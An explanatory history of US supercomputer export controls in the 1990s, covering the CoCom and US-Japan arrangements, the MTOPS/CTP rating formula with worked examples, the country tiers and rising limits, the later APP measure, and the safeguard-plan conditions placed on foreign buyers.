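# US supercomputer export controls in the 1990s and their end-use safeguard plans

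## Why the United States licensed supercomputer exports

In the 1980s and 1990s an American company that wanted to sell one of its fastest computers abroad usually needed an export licence from the US Commerce Department. From the early 1990s the department used a computer's theoretical speed to decide whether it needed special handling, and it made many of the buyers sign a plan that limited who could use the machine and for what. Officials called these machines supercomputers in the export rules until 1996 and high-performance computers, or HPCs, after that.

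### The machines

"Supercomputer" is a relative term. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, used it for the fastest systems of a given moment, which manufacturers built in small runs and sold for tens of millions of dollars each. Around 1985 only a few companies made them. According to *Supercomputers hit their stride*, a mid-1980s article, Cray Research of Minneapolis had about 70% of the market, with some 116 systems installed. Control Data, the company Cray had split from, had placed about 40 Cyber 205s. The other notable makers were the Japanese electronics firms Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC.

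A government could keep track of a few hundred such machines. A subpanel on computer technology pointed out in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) that a supercomputer was large and heavy, it kept an internal record of its users, and its owner needed the manufacturer's help for years after the sale. Factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, with more sales channels than any agency could watch, and in January 1985 Commerce gave up controlling the first wave of them, including the IBM PC-XT. Control still looked practical only at the high end of the computer trade.

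### What the controls were for

The US government was the supercomputer industry's first big customer, and it restricted exports to keep others from using the machines for the same purposes. The history in the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) begins with codebreaking and nuclear weapons. The first ERA 1103, one of the earliest computers built in volume, went to the intelligence community's codebreakers in 1953, and the first Cray-1 went to the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1976. Weapon designers use supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions so that they can test a design without detonating it. Codebreakers use them to work through enormous numbers of possibilities, and navies use them to pick out the faint sound of a submarine from the noise of the sea.

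Officials gave somewhat different reasons for the controls at different times. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) cited the development of nuclear weapons and missiles and the need to stop such weapons spreading. Nine months later, *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* (Bush, 1992) instead cited "cryptology, strategic defense, and submarine warfare." Fitzwater's concerns fit a country trying to build its first bomb or its first long-range missile, while Bush's fit a rival power with its own submarine fleet and ciphers. The United States had developed the controls against the Soviet Union, and by 1991 officials were also applying them to would-be nuclear states.

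Senator John Glenn of Ohio, who wanted tight controls, warned in 1989 that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without conducting a test explosion, the usual sign to the outside world. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War gave his warning more weight. However, how much a supercomputer would help a new nuclear weapons programme was disputed.

Nobody serious expected a complete barrier. In the Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), analysts working for Congress wrote that export controls could not fully block the spread of weapons but could make the task harder. Goodman and colleagues set out what had to be true for even this modest aim to make sense:

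- Some problems of great importance to national security can be solved only with high-performance computers, or can be solved only badly without them.
- Some countries of concern have the scientists and the military capacity to work on those problems.
- The computers have features that let governments control them effectively.

The policy was justified only if such problems and such countries existed, and it could work only if governments could control the machines. Goodman and colleagues thought that all three conditions had held during the Cold War. In 1995 they thought the conditions still held, though less strongly, and expected them to weaken further.

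### Dual use and the export licence

Supercomputers are dual-use goods, which the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* defines as commodities, software or technology with both civilian and military applications. According to the National Research Council, programmers at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory wrote DYNA3D in the 1970s to simulate underground nuclear tests, and a commercial descendant now simulates car crashes. Time's *Technology* column reported that by the late 1980s engineers were using supercomputers to design cars and jet engines, and biochemists were using them to choose which molecules to test as medicines.

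The same supercomputer could run civilian or military programs, so an official deciding on a sale had to look at the buyer. The export rules depended on the end user, meaning whoever operates the computer, and the end use, meaning what the operator computes on it. Diversion is the transfer of an exported computer to a user or a use that the government did not authorise. It can happen without moving the computer. The National Academies subpanel described "diversion-in-place", in which a supercomputer stays in the weather research centre that bought it but runs military programs. A customs officer can catch a machine in transit, but detecting diversion-in-place requires knowing what the centre is computing.

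An export licence was the government's approval of a particular sale, sometimes with conditions. Through the mid-1980s, nearly every computer bound for a Communist country needed one, and approval depended on the politics of the time. Under President Ford, Control Data obtained permission to sell several of its Cyber machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries. The Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled a number of sales of high-end computers in response to Soviet human rights policies and the invasion of Afghanistan.

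The Commerce Department drew its authority to license these exports from the Export Administration Act of 1979, which lapsed in 1990. President George H. W. Bush kept the rules in force by declaring a national emergency and using his emergency economic powers, and President Clinton was still relying on such powers in 1995.

Commerce had the power to decide, but other departments had a say. For supercomputers in the 1980s an interagency working group under Commerce's lead handled the cases. Clinton (1995), in *Administration of Export Controls*, an executive order, laid down a general procedure for all dual-use licences, and it shows how the balance between the agencies worked in the later 1990s:

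1. Within nine days of registering an application, Commerce asked the exporter for anything missing and referred the case to the agencies that wanted to see it. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could each review any application.
2. A reviewing agency had 30 days to recommend approval or denial. To recommend denial it had to cite a basis in both the statute and the regulations. If it sent no recommendation, Commerce treated it as having no objection.
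3. If the agencies disagreed, an interagency committee took up the case, and its chair, whom Commerce appointed, decided it.
4. An agency that lost could appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the President. The committee and the board decided by majority vote.

The whole process was to take no more than 90 days, not counting time officials spent checking on the buyer, seeking assurances from the buyer's government or consulting a foreign government under an agreement. The Defense Department formally had a way to take any sale to the President, but in practice the burden fell on whoever wanted to stop the sale. An agency that said nothing had in effect consented, and one that objected had to do so on time and give its legal grounds. A senior presidential appointee had to sign any appeal.

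### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Refusing to export a product achieved little if an American ally would sell the same thing. According to the National Academies, President Truman sent his Secretary of Commerce, Averell Harriman, to Europe after World War II to enlist the allies in denying technology to the Soviet bloc. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, based in Paris. Its members kept a common list of controlled goods and consulted often. CoCom's force came from its members' power to block one another's exports.

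Goodman and colleagues judged the embargo on computers effective "beyond reasonable expectations", with few cases in which a hostile country secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. A count of known cases proves little by itself, because successful smuggling goes undetected. What visitors found afterwards is better evidence. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, wrote that the collapse of the Eastern bloc confirmed the "woeful state" of its technology. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, a paper by American and Russian specialists, described Soviet users who had relied almost entirely on Soviet-built machines. They attributed the problem partly to the embargo, but also to Soviet planners, who had forbidden their own designers to use Western components, and to the country's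 chip industry, which could not produce good parts in quantity.

After the Soviet bloc collapsed, CoCom's members could no longer agree on which countries to control, and it ended in 1994. By July 1996 they had negotiated its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 33 states were taking part by 1998. Wassenaar is much looser. Its members keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each government decides whether to license an export, and the others cannot overturn its decision. Members report their transfers twice a year and report refusals on sensitive items within 60 days, but one member can still make a sale that another has just refused. Supercomputer controls therefore came to depend a good deal on American rules and on whatever Washington could agree with the other countries that built the machines.

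### The arrangement with Japan

During the 1970s, American makers had no foreign competition in the supercomputer market. The Japanese government then funded research programmes intended to put its computer firms at the leading edge, and Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC entered the supercomputer business in 1983. Within a few years their machines matched Cray's. American makers also depended on them for parts. In January 1987 FCCSET, a White House committee on science and engineering, reported that a large fraction of the chips in a Cray were Japanese, and that Fujitsu, Cray's main supplier, was likely to become its main foreign competitor.

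If the United States refused a sale that Japan allowed, the buyer would still get a supercomputer and Cray would lose the order. The two governments therefore agreed in 1984 to coordinate their supercomputer exports to other countries. Their arrangement covered non-Communist buyers too, unlike CoCom, which reviewed only sales to the Communist world. McLoughlin and Fergusson call the arrangement the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputers specifically to stop the spread of weapons.

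For seven years the arrangement applied to a list of named machines, the ten or so fastest on the market. The two governments did not publish the list, and the Commerce Department issued no written regulations. Commerce settled informally with the few American manufacturers which computers counted as supercomputers and what precautions each sale required. It brought a new model under the controls once the model's speed passed 100 million floating-point operations per second.

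The unpublished agreement was workable with so few companies and sales, but the companies disliked it. Because they could not see its terms, they came to regard the decisions as arbitrary. They also suspected that Tokyo was more lenient with its own firms. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) records their complaint that Japanese makers were selling in markets closed to Americans. The complaint came from interested parties, and outsiders could not check it because the agreement was unpublished. In 1988 Congress required Commerce to publish a definition of a supercomputer. Commerce proposed one that December and another in January 1990, then held off on a final version.

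By late 1990 the named list was failing for several reasons. Relations with the Soviet Union were improving, which weakened the case for strict controls. Several European firms looked ready to enter the market, and the arrangement did not bind them. New models were also appearing too quickly for a list to stay current. American and Japanese officials renegotiated the arrangement between March and June 1991, and Fitzwater announced the result on 7 June.

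The new arrangement defined a supercomputer as any computer rated above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), instead of naming specific machines. Each government had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. The two governments would consult before any sale to a country that raised a security or proliferation concern, such as one that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the buyer would have to accept strict safeguards. Some applications would be denied. Sales to friendly countries became simpler, which mattered commercially because most American supercomputer exports went to Western Europe and Japan.

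The controls used a published speed threshold, so exporters could tell for themselves whether a new model was covered. The threshold applied to any computer that was fast enough, regardless of its intended market. By 1993, companies that made workstations, the powerful desktop computers engineers used, were finding their products classed as supercomputers.

The United States also could not change the threshold alone. When the Clinton administration sought to raise it in 1993, it had to negotiate with Japan again and got a smaller increase than it wanted. The hoped-for extension to Europe moved even more slowly, and late in 1995 Goodman and colleagues still listed only the United States and Japan as supplier states.

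### The threshold and the safeguard plan

From 1991, the controls relied on a speed threshold and a safeguard plan. Officials reviewed sales of computers rated above the threshold, which needed a licence or had to meet extra conditions. In the safeguard plan, the buyer accepted limits on who could use the computer after delivery and for what purposes. Precautions could include round-the-clock surveillance and audits of the machine's activity records.

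People fought over the threshold and the safeguards for the rest of the decade. Manufacturers and their allies in government wanted the threshold to rise as fast as the performance of ordinary computers, and believed the burden of the safeguards drove customers elsewhere. The National Academies subpanel took a middle position. It wanted to drop the safeguard plan for CoCom countries and thought end-use conditions might make some sales to the Soviet Union acceptable, but advised against relying on them where violations would be hard to detect. Advocates of nonproliferation feared that each increase in the threshold would give weapon designers better tools. In September 1995, when another increase was expected, the Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995) urged Tokyo not to weaken its own security "just to help President Clinton win California".

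The two sides disagreed partly about priorities, which no evidence could have settled. They also disagreed about three questions of fact: whether a weapons programme needed the controlled computers at all, whether a buyer who was refused one could get the same power by linking ordinary machines together, and whether an inspector examining an exported computer could tell what it had been used for.

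## How computers were rated in MTOPS and how the thresholds rose

To find out whether a computer needed a licence, an American exporter in the 1990s first calculated its composite theoretical performance, or CTP, which could be done from a data sheet without having to run a program. The exporter looked up how fast the processors could add and multiply, combined the figures using a formula in the export rules, and compared the resulting MTOPS rating with the limit for the buyer's country.

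Commerce's proposed definitions of 1988 and 1990 used megaflops, or millions of floating-point operations per second. Floating-point numbers consist of a string of digits and an exponent, and most scientific programs use them. The 1991 agreement with Japan brought in MTOPS instead. The change irritated some people in the industry. In *You'll love the Commerce Department's proposed 'super' definition*, the computer designer Gordon Bell complained that President Bush had asked Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration to open negotiations with other supplier countries, and that the bureau had for some reason taken this as a mandate to attempt a new definition.

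### The CTP formula

The formula was in a technical note at the end of the computer section of Commerce's control list. Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration revised the note in February 1994 in *Computers* (1994). The bureau was renamed in 2002, and the version below is the one the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) printed when it stopped using CTP for computers.

The exporter starts with the "computing elements", typically the arithmetic units inside a processor. A processor that can do an addition and a multiplication in the same cycle counts as two elements. Elements that only run disk drives, displays or communications do not count. The calculation then has three steps:

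1. Divide one by the time an operation takes, in microseconds. The result is the element's calculating rate, R, in millions of operations per second. The exporter uses the shortest time that the manufacturer certifies. A floating-point operation counts in full, while an addition of whole numbers counts as a third of an operation.
2. Multiply R by the word-length adjustment, L = 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the length of the numbers in bits. L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers, so the same rate earns a higher rating on longer, more precise numbers. The exporter repeats this for every length the element can handle and keeps the highest result, the theoretical performance or TP.
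3. List the elements from fastest to slowest and add them at a discount: CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ.

The discount C depends on how tightly the elements are connected. If they share memory, C is 0.75 for every element after the first. If they have separate memories and exchange data over links, C is 0.75 for elements 2 to 32, 0.60 for elements 33 to 64, 0.45 for elements 65 to 256, and 0.30 for any beyond that. The exporter lowers C further, in proportion, if an element's links carry less than 20 megabytes per second, but this reduction does not apply to elements 2 to 12 if they are faster than 50 MTOPS. In many large machines, small groups of processors share memory and links join the groups. The exporter then rates each group first and combines the groups afterward.

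A real rating can anchor an example. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip came to 408.33 MTOPS. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, is the auditor that works for Congress.) The formula reproduces that figure if the chip completes one floating-point operation per cycle, which makes R 350, on numbers 80 bits long, which makes L 1/3 + 80/96, or about 1.167. Suppose a manufacturer builds larger machines from the same chip, with links of at least 20 megabytes per second where it needs them:

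| Machine | Calculation | CTP in MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor | 350 × 1.167 | 408 |
| 4 processors sharing memory | 408.33 × (1 + 3 × 0.75) | 1,327 |
| 6 processors sharing memory | 408.33 × (1 + 5 × 0.75) | 1,940 |
| 7 processors sharing memory | 408.33 × (1 + 6 × 0.75) | 2,246 |
| 64 processors in 16 linked groups of 4 | 1,327.08 × (1 + 7 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.60) | 14,664 |

A machine with six of these chips rates just below 2,000 MTOPS, and one with seven rates above it. This mattered in 1998 because 2,000 MTOPS was then the limit for military buyers in China. Adding the ratings of all 64 processors in the largest machine would give 26,133 MTOPS, but the discounts reduce that total by 44%.

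CTP was convenient for a licensing office because two people with the same data sheet should get the same number, even for a machine that had not been built. However, GAO pointed out that a higher rating indicated more raw speed in principle, not the actual performance of a given machine on a given application. The formula had no term for memory speed, and increasing a link's speed beyond 20 megabytes per second did not change the rating. Two computers with equal ratings could therefore perform quite differently on the same weapons code or weather model.

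### Upgrades and the final configuration

Commerce applied its limits to the computer that would exist after a shipment. Otherwise, a buyer could have ordered a large machine in instalments, each below the limit. Commerce's advice to exporters, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, gives an example from when the limit for countries such as China was 190,000 MTOPS. If a buyer with a 69,000 MTOPS system orders equipment that adds 140,000, the exporter must enter 209,000 on the application, which is above the limit even though each part alone is below it.

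In the same guidance, the bureau warned that a combined system's CTP is not always the sum of the separate ratings. The shortfall depends on how the systems are connected. If the old and new processors are identical and all share memory, the combined rating is lower than the sum by only a quarter of one processor's rating. If the two systems remain separate groups joined by links, the exporter counts at most 0.75 of the smaller system's rating. The total is then at most 140,000 + 0.75 × 69,000 = 191,750 MTOPS, barely over the limit.

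Commerce applied the same principle to licence exceptions, which allowed exports without an individual licence on stated conditions. An exporter could not use one for parts that it knew would raise a computer above the limit for the buyer's country.

### From one definition to four tiers

Computers rated far below the 195 MTOPS that defined a supercomputer still needed ordinary export licenses. Until September 1993, Commerce restricted exports of computers rated at 12.5 MTOPS or more, according to *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, a news report from that month. The Clinton administration then lifted restrictions on machines up to 194 MTOPS, asked CoCom to agree to a level of 500 MTOPS, and announced that it would redefine a supercomputer as a machine of 2,000 MTOPS or more.

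Negotiations abroad lowered the last two figures. CoCom's members settled on 260. Japan objected to the 2,000 level and would accept only 1,500, McLoughlin and Fergusson write. Commerce set the definition at 1,500 in its February 1994 rule and added that the United States was still seeking 2,000. The administration had only announced the 2,000 definition, though some later histories say it took effect in 1993.

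The limits already varied by country. The Bureau of Export Administration's 1994 rule let exporters send computers of up to 1,000 MTOPS to many friendly destinations without an individual licence. The limit was 500 MTOPS for countries on a nuclear nonproliferation list, and China was not eligible for this treatment.

The bureau also decided that when a higher limit made a model exportable without an individual licence, foreign buyers who had already accepted licence conditions on that model no longer had to meet them. They still had to follow the general rules on re-export and prohibited activities, and they remained liable for earlier violations.

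In January 1996, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), Commerce divided the world into four groups of countries, called computer tiers, with a different limit for each. GAO counted the countries in each tier:

| Tier | Countries | Highest rating without an individual licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and New Zealand | No limit |
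| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, South-East Asian allies, Poland, Hungary and South Africa | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Vietnam and the Middle East | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| 4 | 7: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | A virtual embargo |

Officials assigned each country to a tier based on six factors: its weapons programmes, its membership of nonproliferation agreements, the quality of its own export controls, its relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions, and its licensing history. Hong Kong went into Tier 2, although China, which was about to take it over, went into Tier 3. Israel also went into Tier 3, despite being a close American partner.

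The arguments of the following years were mostly about Tier 3, where the limit depended on both the machine and the buyer. Exporters could generally sell computers of up to 2,000 MTOPS to anyone. Computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS needed a licence if they were going to a military buyer or a weapons programme, but not if they were going to a civilian, and computers above 7,000 MTOPS always needed one. Commerce gave the example of a 5,000-MTOPS graphics workstation, which an American company could send to a civilian user in India without a licence. The company had to decide for itself whether the user was civilian, and from 1998 a new law also required it to give Commerce ten days' notice of such sales.

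The government could still require a licence for a computer of any speed if the buyer would use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles. The licence exception also carried conditions, which the Federal Register (2002), the US government's official journal, described a few years later. The buyer could not pass the computer on without authorisation. It also could not give nationals of Tier 4 countries access, in person or over a network, though Commerce made some allowance for commercial firms.

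### How far the limits rose

The 1996 limits for Tiers 2 and 3 lasted until August 1999, when Commerce published the first of several increases (Federal Register, 1999). The Bureau of Export Administration issued another in March 2000 and a third that October, in its *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). Commerce's web page for exporters, *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, described the October change and the much larger one that President Clinton announced ten days before he left office. President George W. Bush's administration announced the rise to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, and it took effect on 5 March.

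The table shows the main limits in MTOPS. For the tiers, a limit is the highest rating of a computer that an exporter could ship without an individual licence.

| In force from | Supercomputer definition | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | – | – | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | – | – | – |
| January 1996 | Term dropped | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
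| August 1999 | – | 20,000 | 12,300 | 2,000 |
| 23 January 2000 | – | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| March 2000 | – | 33,000 | 20,000 | 6,500 |
| 14 August 2000 | – | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| 13 October 2000 | – | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 19 January 2001 | – | Merged into Tier 1, no limit | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 5 March 2002 | – | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS in under eleven years, a 974-fold increase that amounts to doubling about every 13 months. The two figures are not quite comparable, because 195 defined a supercomputer for buyers everywhere and 190,000 applied only to Tier 3. The military column allows a cleaner comparison and shows a more abrupt change. The limit for military buyers in Tier 3 was 2,000 MTOPS until late January 2000 and 190,000 just over two years later, 95 times as high. In October 2000 Commerce stopped setting separate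 limits for civilian and military buyers, four years and nine months after introducing them.

Chronologies of these changes often disagree, partly because announcements came months before the changes took effect. The 1998 law required the President to report to Congress and wait before raising the level at which exporters had to give notice of a Tier 3 sale. Commerce timed the August 2000 increase for military buyers to coincide with an increase in that notification level. The notification level rose to 28,000 MTOPS in February 2001 and 85,000 in March. It then matched the licensing limit, so exporters no longer had to give separate notice of sales under the licence exception.

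The formula can also be used to test one explanation of the 2002 figure. McLoughlin and Fergusson relay a report that the government wanted to free a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips from export controls. They give 6,500 MTOPS for one chip and 190,000 for the server. If each chip after the first is counted at the standard 0.75, 32 such chips come to about 157,600. The server would have needed chips of about 7,800 MTOPS to reach 190,000, so the report probably combined the rating of one version of the chip with that of a server built from another.

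### The limit in the control list itself

Besides the tier limits, Commerce had a basic threshold in its control list, the catalogue of goods subject to licensing. Computers below this threshold needed no licence for most destinations, while those above it needed either a licence or a licence exception, depending on the tier limits. In early 2001, for example, an exporter could sell a 20,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese company under the exception, subject to its conditions, and could sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer without using the exception.

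The control-list threshold for national security was 260 MTOPS until 1998, when Commerce raised it to 2,000. By January 2001 it was 6,500. Commerce raised it to 28,000 in March 2002, after agreement among the Wassenaar countries, and to 190,000 in December 2003, as announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The last increase matched the threshold to the Tier 3 limit, so a computer of up to 190,000 MTOPS could go to China or Russia without a licence or licence exception, unless the exporter knew of a prohibited use.

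Commerce also used CTP to extend its authority to foreign-made computers. Under the March 2002 rules, a foreign manufacturer selling to a Tier 3 country had to follow American export rules if the computer exceeded 85,000 MTOPS and contained any controlled American chip other than memory. For Tier 4, the threshold was 28,000 MTOPS.

### Licences and exports after 1996

License applications fell sharply once the tiers were in place. GAO found that exporters filed 459 applications for high-performance computers in fiscal 1995 and 125 in fiscal 1997. Commerce approved 395 of the 1995 applications and denied one, and the other 63 were withdrawn. Of the 1997 applications, it approved 42 and denied six, and the other 77 were withdrawn.

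American companies' exports of high-performance computers, by contrast, rose from 123 in fiscal 1994 to 301 in 1995, 815 in 1996 and 3,330 in 1997. The early figures cover machines above 1,500 MTOPS and the later ones mostly cover machines of 2,000 or more, so the real growth was, if anything, larger. GAO cautioned against attributing all of it to the new rules. Computers were getting faster anyway, and each year more ordinary models passed 2,000 MTOPS. About 85% of the machines exported between January 1996 and September 1997 were rated between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS.

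Of the almost 4,000 machines exported in those 21 months, 72% went to Tier 1 countries and only 220, or 5.5%, to Tier 3. China bought 77 of the Tier 3 machines, Israel 48, Russia 28 and India 19. Only one machine rated above 13,000 MTOPS went to a Tier 3 country. The combined rating of all the exports was about that of 37,000 of the Pentium II computers in the example above.

Tier 3 was thus a small part of the trade, and its buyers mostly got machines near the bottom of the controlled range. But the government now reviewed few sales individually before shipment. Companies made almost 96% of the exports over two years without a licence, including all the sales to China and India between January 1996 and September 1997.

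### The switch to adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 Commerce replaced CTP with a new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP). The Bureau of Industry and Security said that CTP no longer separated the machines the bureau wanted to control from others. By then cheap desktop chips had special instructions for sound and pictures that performed many operations on short numbers. CTP counted these operations and so overstated the chips' scientific performance by as much as a factor of two. It also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, expensive machines whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers.

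Since 1999 people had suggested various replacements. The simplest was to count the processors, and the more elaborate ones took account of the speed of memory and links. The bureau found that all of these either raised problems of definition or required manufacturers to hand over more confidential data. It settled on a formula that was simpler than CTP:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

Here R is the number of floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more that a processor can perform per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The weights roughly reflect how the two kinds compared over a range of applications. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second. Operations on shorter numbers are not counted, and additional processors are not discounted.

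The Wassenaar countries agreed on a first limit of 0.75 WT in December 2005. An ordinary processor that runs at 2 gigahertz and performs four qualifying operations per cycle has an R of 0.008 teraflops and an APP of 0.0024 WT, so a manufacturer could put 312 of them into one computer without passing the limit. With vector processors of the same raw speed, the maximum was 104. Exporters did not calculate a combined APP for computers joined only by an ordinary local network.

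For each of its other limits, Commerce found a chip with a CTP close to the old limit, worked out that chip's APP and rounded up. The limit for states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism went from 6 MTOPS to 0.00001 WT. The old figure was close to the rating of Intel's 386, a chip from the 1980s.

The new limit was looser than the old one. Every computer rated at up to 190,000 MTOPS fell below 0.75 WT, and so did some faster ones. The bureau expected licence applications for high-performance computers to drop by about 90%, or only six applications, over the following six months. The industry had filed 459 in fiscal 1995.

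Officials kept APP and continued to raise the limit. The Wassenaar countries agreed on a higher limit in December 2015, and the President reported the change to Congress in June 2016, as the 1998 law still required. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security put it into force that September with *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

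## What a safeguard plan required of the buyer

The agencies that reviewed a licence application could approve the sale with conditions on how the buyer ran the machine. The Bureau of Export Administration published a list of 36 such conditions in January 1996, in the same rule that created the four tiers. Officials chose which of them applied to each licence and told the exporter. The exporter then submitted a safeguard plan containing those conditions. The buyer had to sign the plan, and the buyer's government had to certify it.

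Only sales that needed a licence could require a plan, so each rise in the thresholds also ended the safeguards on the machines that newly fell below them. *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, an article by the Wisconsin Project, a think tank that wanted tight controls, describes one case. An interagency group on nuclear exports had voted against selling a Cray to an Israeli site that was closed to visitors. A Cray official explained that the machine "was going into a black hole". The government then stopped requiring security plans for computers below 7,000 MTOPS, so officials could approve the sale even though no American would be able to see the computer.

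### The 36 conditions

The table groups the conditions by subject and uses the bureau's own numbering.

| Subject | Conditions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery, premises and resale | 1, 2, 11, 13, 26 | Guarded shipment; one secure building; no resale or move without Commerce's approval; no design or manufacturing know-how sent with the machine |
| Uses and software | 3–5 | Approved uses and users only, and only software that supports those uses |
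| Who may use it | 12, 31 | No access for Tier 4 nationals; a peer review group at universities |
| Passwords | 16–20 | Frequent changes, under a system that the exporter controls |
| Terminals and networks | 21–23 | No outside connections without approval |
| Operating system and logs | 14, 15 | Separate development and production modes; records of all use |
| Processor time | 34 | A monthly limit |
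| Buyer's staff and committees | 6, 8, 30 | Security staff who inspect programs and logs; three bodies to run the centre |
| Exporter's staff | 7, 9, 24, 25, 36 | Representatives on site or on call; all maintenance; control of spare parts |
| Reports and audits | 10, 27–29 | Monthly reports, quarterly audits, prompt reporting of suspected violations |
| Inspection | 32, 33 | Access to the premises, logs and users' files |
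| Remote monitoring | 35 | A link through which the exporter can watch the machine's work |

Some of these conditions guarded against theft of the computer. The exporter had to send it under guard or close monitoring, by the most secure route available, without using the services of any Tier 4 country. The buyer had to keep it in one building under round-the-clock supervision and admit as few people as possible to the machine room. The buyer also needed written permission from Commerce to sell the computer or move it to another user in the same country.

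Most of the list dealt with diversion-in-place. The licence named the permitted activities and users, and the buyer needed Commerce's written permission to change either. Nationals of Tier 4 countries could not enter the centre or hold a password, and nobody else could run work for them. The centre could not knowingly connect to a network they operated.

The exporter's representatives installed the password system, and nobody else could alter it. Security staff at the centre changed individual passwords often and at unpredictable intervals. They could refuse a password to anyone, and a user who misused one lost access.

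The restrictions on networks were severe by the standards of 1996, when many universities already had internet connections. The buyer could not link the computer to any machine outside the centre, and generally could not install terminals elsewhere, unless Commerce agreed. If Commerce allowed remote terminals, the buyer had to protect them as well as the computer and connect them by a dedicated line. Remote users got only a small share of the processor time and memory, and security staff checked each user's identity before connecting them. Data from outside had to pass through a separate processor so that staff could examine it before it reached the computer.

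Officials could also set a monthly limit on processor time in the licence, and the buyer needed Commerce's written approval before exceeding it. Secret work would require extra processor time, so a limit close to what the approved work needed left little time for anything else.

### Development mode and production mode

Research groups write their own programs and keep changing them. If officials had approved a fixed set of programs and then let users rewrite them freely, the approval would have meant little. Under condition 14 the centre therefore ran the computer in two modes, and the operating system labelled and tracked every job as one or the other. A new program went through these steps:

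1. The centre verified that the proposed application matched the uses in the licence.
2. In development mode, users wrote, edited and tested the program with ordinary tools, such as compilers and debuggers. The centre limited how much of the computer's resources they could draw on, and security staff could inspect the program at any point.
3. When the program was ready for full-scale work, the security staff and the exporter's representatives certified that it matched the approved uses.
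4. In production mode, users could draw on the full resources of the computer. They could not modify any program or use a tool capable of modifying one.
5. For each production job, the operating system recorded how the program ran, in enough detail for someone to produce a statistical profile of it.
6. If users wanted to change a certified program, the security staff had to approve the change under the guidance of the exporter's representatives.

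Either mode would have hindered a user with a secret weapons program. In development mode he could write any program, subject to inspection, but could not run a large calculation if the limits were tight. In production mode he had the computing power but could run only certified programs.

The bureau did not specify what a profile should contain. Memory use, running time and the pattern of reading and writing data would be natural choices. A weather model that runs every day should have a similar profile each time, so a sudden change would give the staff a reason to examine the job more closely.

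A weakness of certification was that it applied to programs, and many scientific programs do quite different jobs depending on the data. The same airflow program can calculate the drag on a lorry or on a missile if the user supplies the shape. The list partly addressed this by having security staff take random samples of data and allowing them to stop a running job and examine its output. People disagreed about whether anyone could recognise weapons work from such samples.

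### Who did the checking

Security staff chosen by the buyer or its government did much of the daily work. They read the usage logs every day, kept them for at least a year and reported any breach to their own government and to the exporter. A steering committee made up entirely of the importing country's nationals oversaw the centre. These arrangements could stop a professor from misusing the machine, but they could do little if the government itself wanted to misuse it, because it might well have chosen the security staff.

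Officials could add a second check by requiring the exporter to keep its own representatives at the centre or nearby. They had to be present when staff opened accounts, assigned passwords, sampled data, produced the daily logs or certified programs. Only the representatives could see the operating system's source code, which made it harder for anyone else to tamper with the logging. They also did all the maintenance, had sole access to the spare-parts store and had to account for every part.

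The Next Platform, a trade publication, gives the example of Christidis, an engineer who worked in China on IBM supercomputers for the national weather agency. As a condition of the export licence, the US government required an American citizen to check the logs, which listed every run of an application. Christidis did this alongside his engineering work and wrote quarterly reports on whether the agency was using the machine only to forecast weather.

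The exporter was well placed to watch for violations because it knew the machine better than any official did, but it also hoped to sell the customer the next one. Condition 28 required it to report any information about a possible violation immediately. Commerce could then suspend or end the licence, stop the shipment of spare parts and refuse further licences for them. Losing spare parts was a serious threat to a buyer whose computer depended on its manufacturer for years. The exporter would also have lost business, so it had reason to prevent violations but also to avoid reporting any that occurred.

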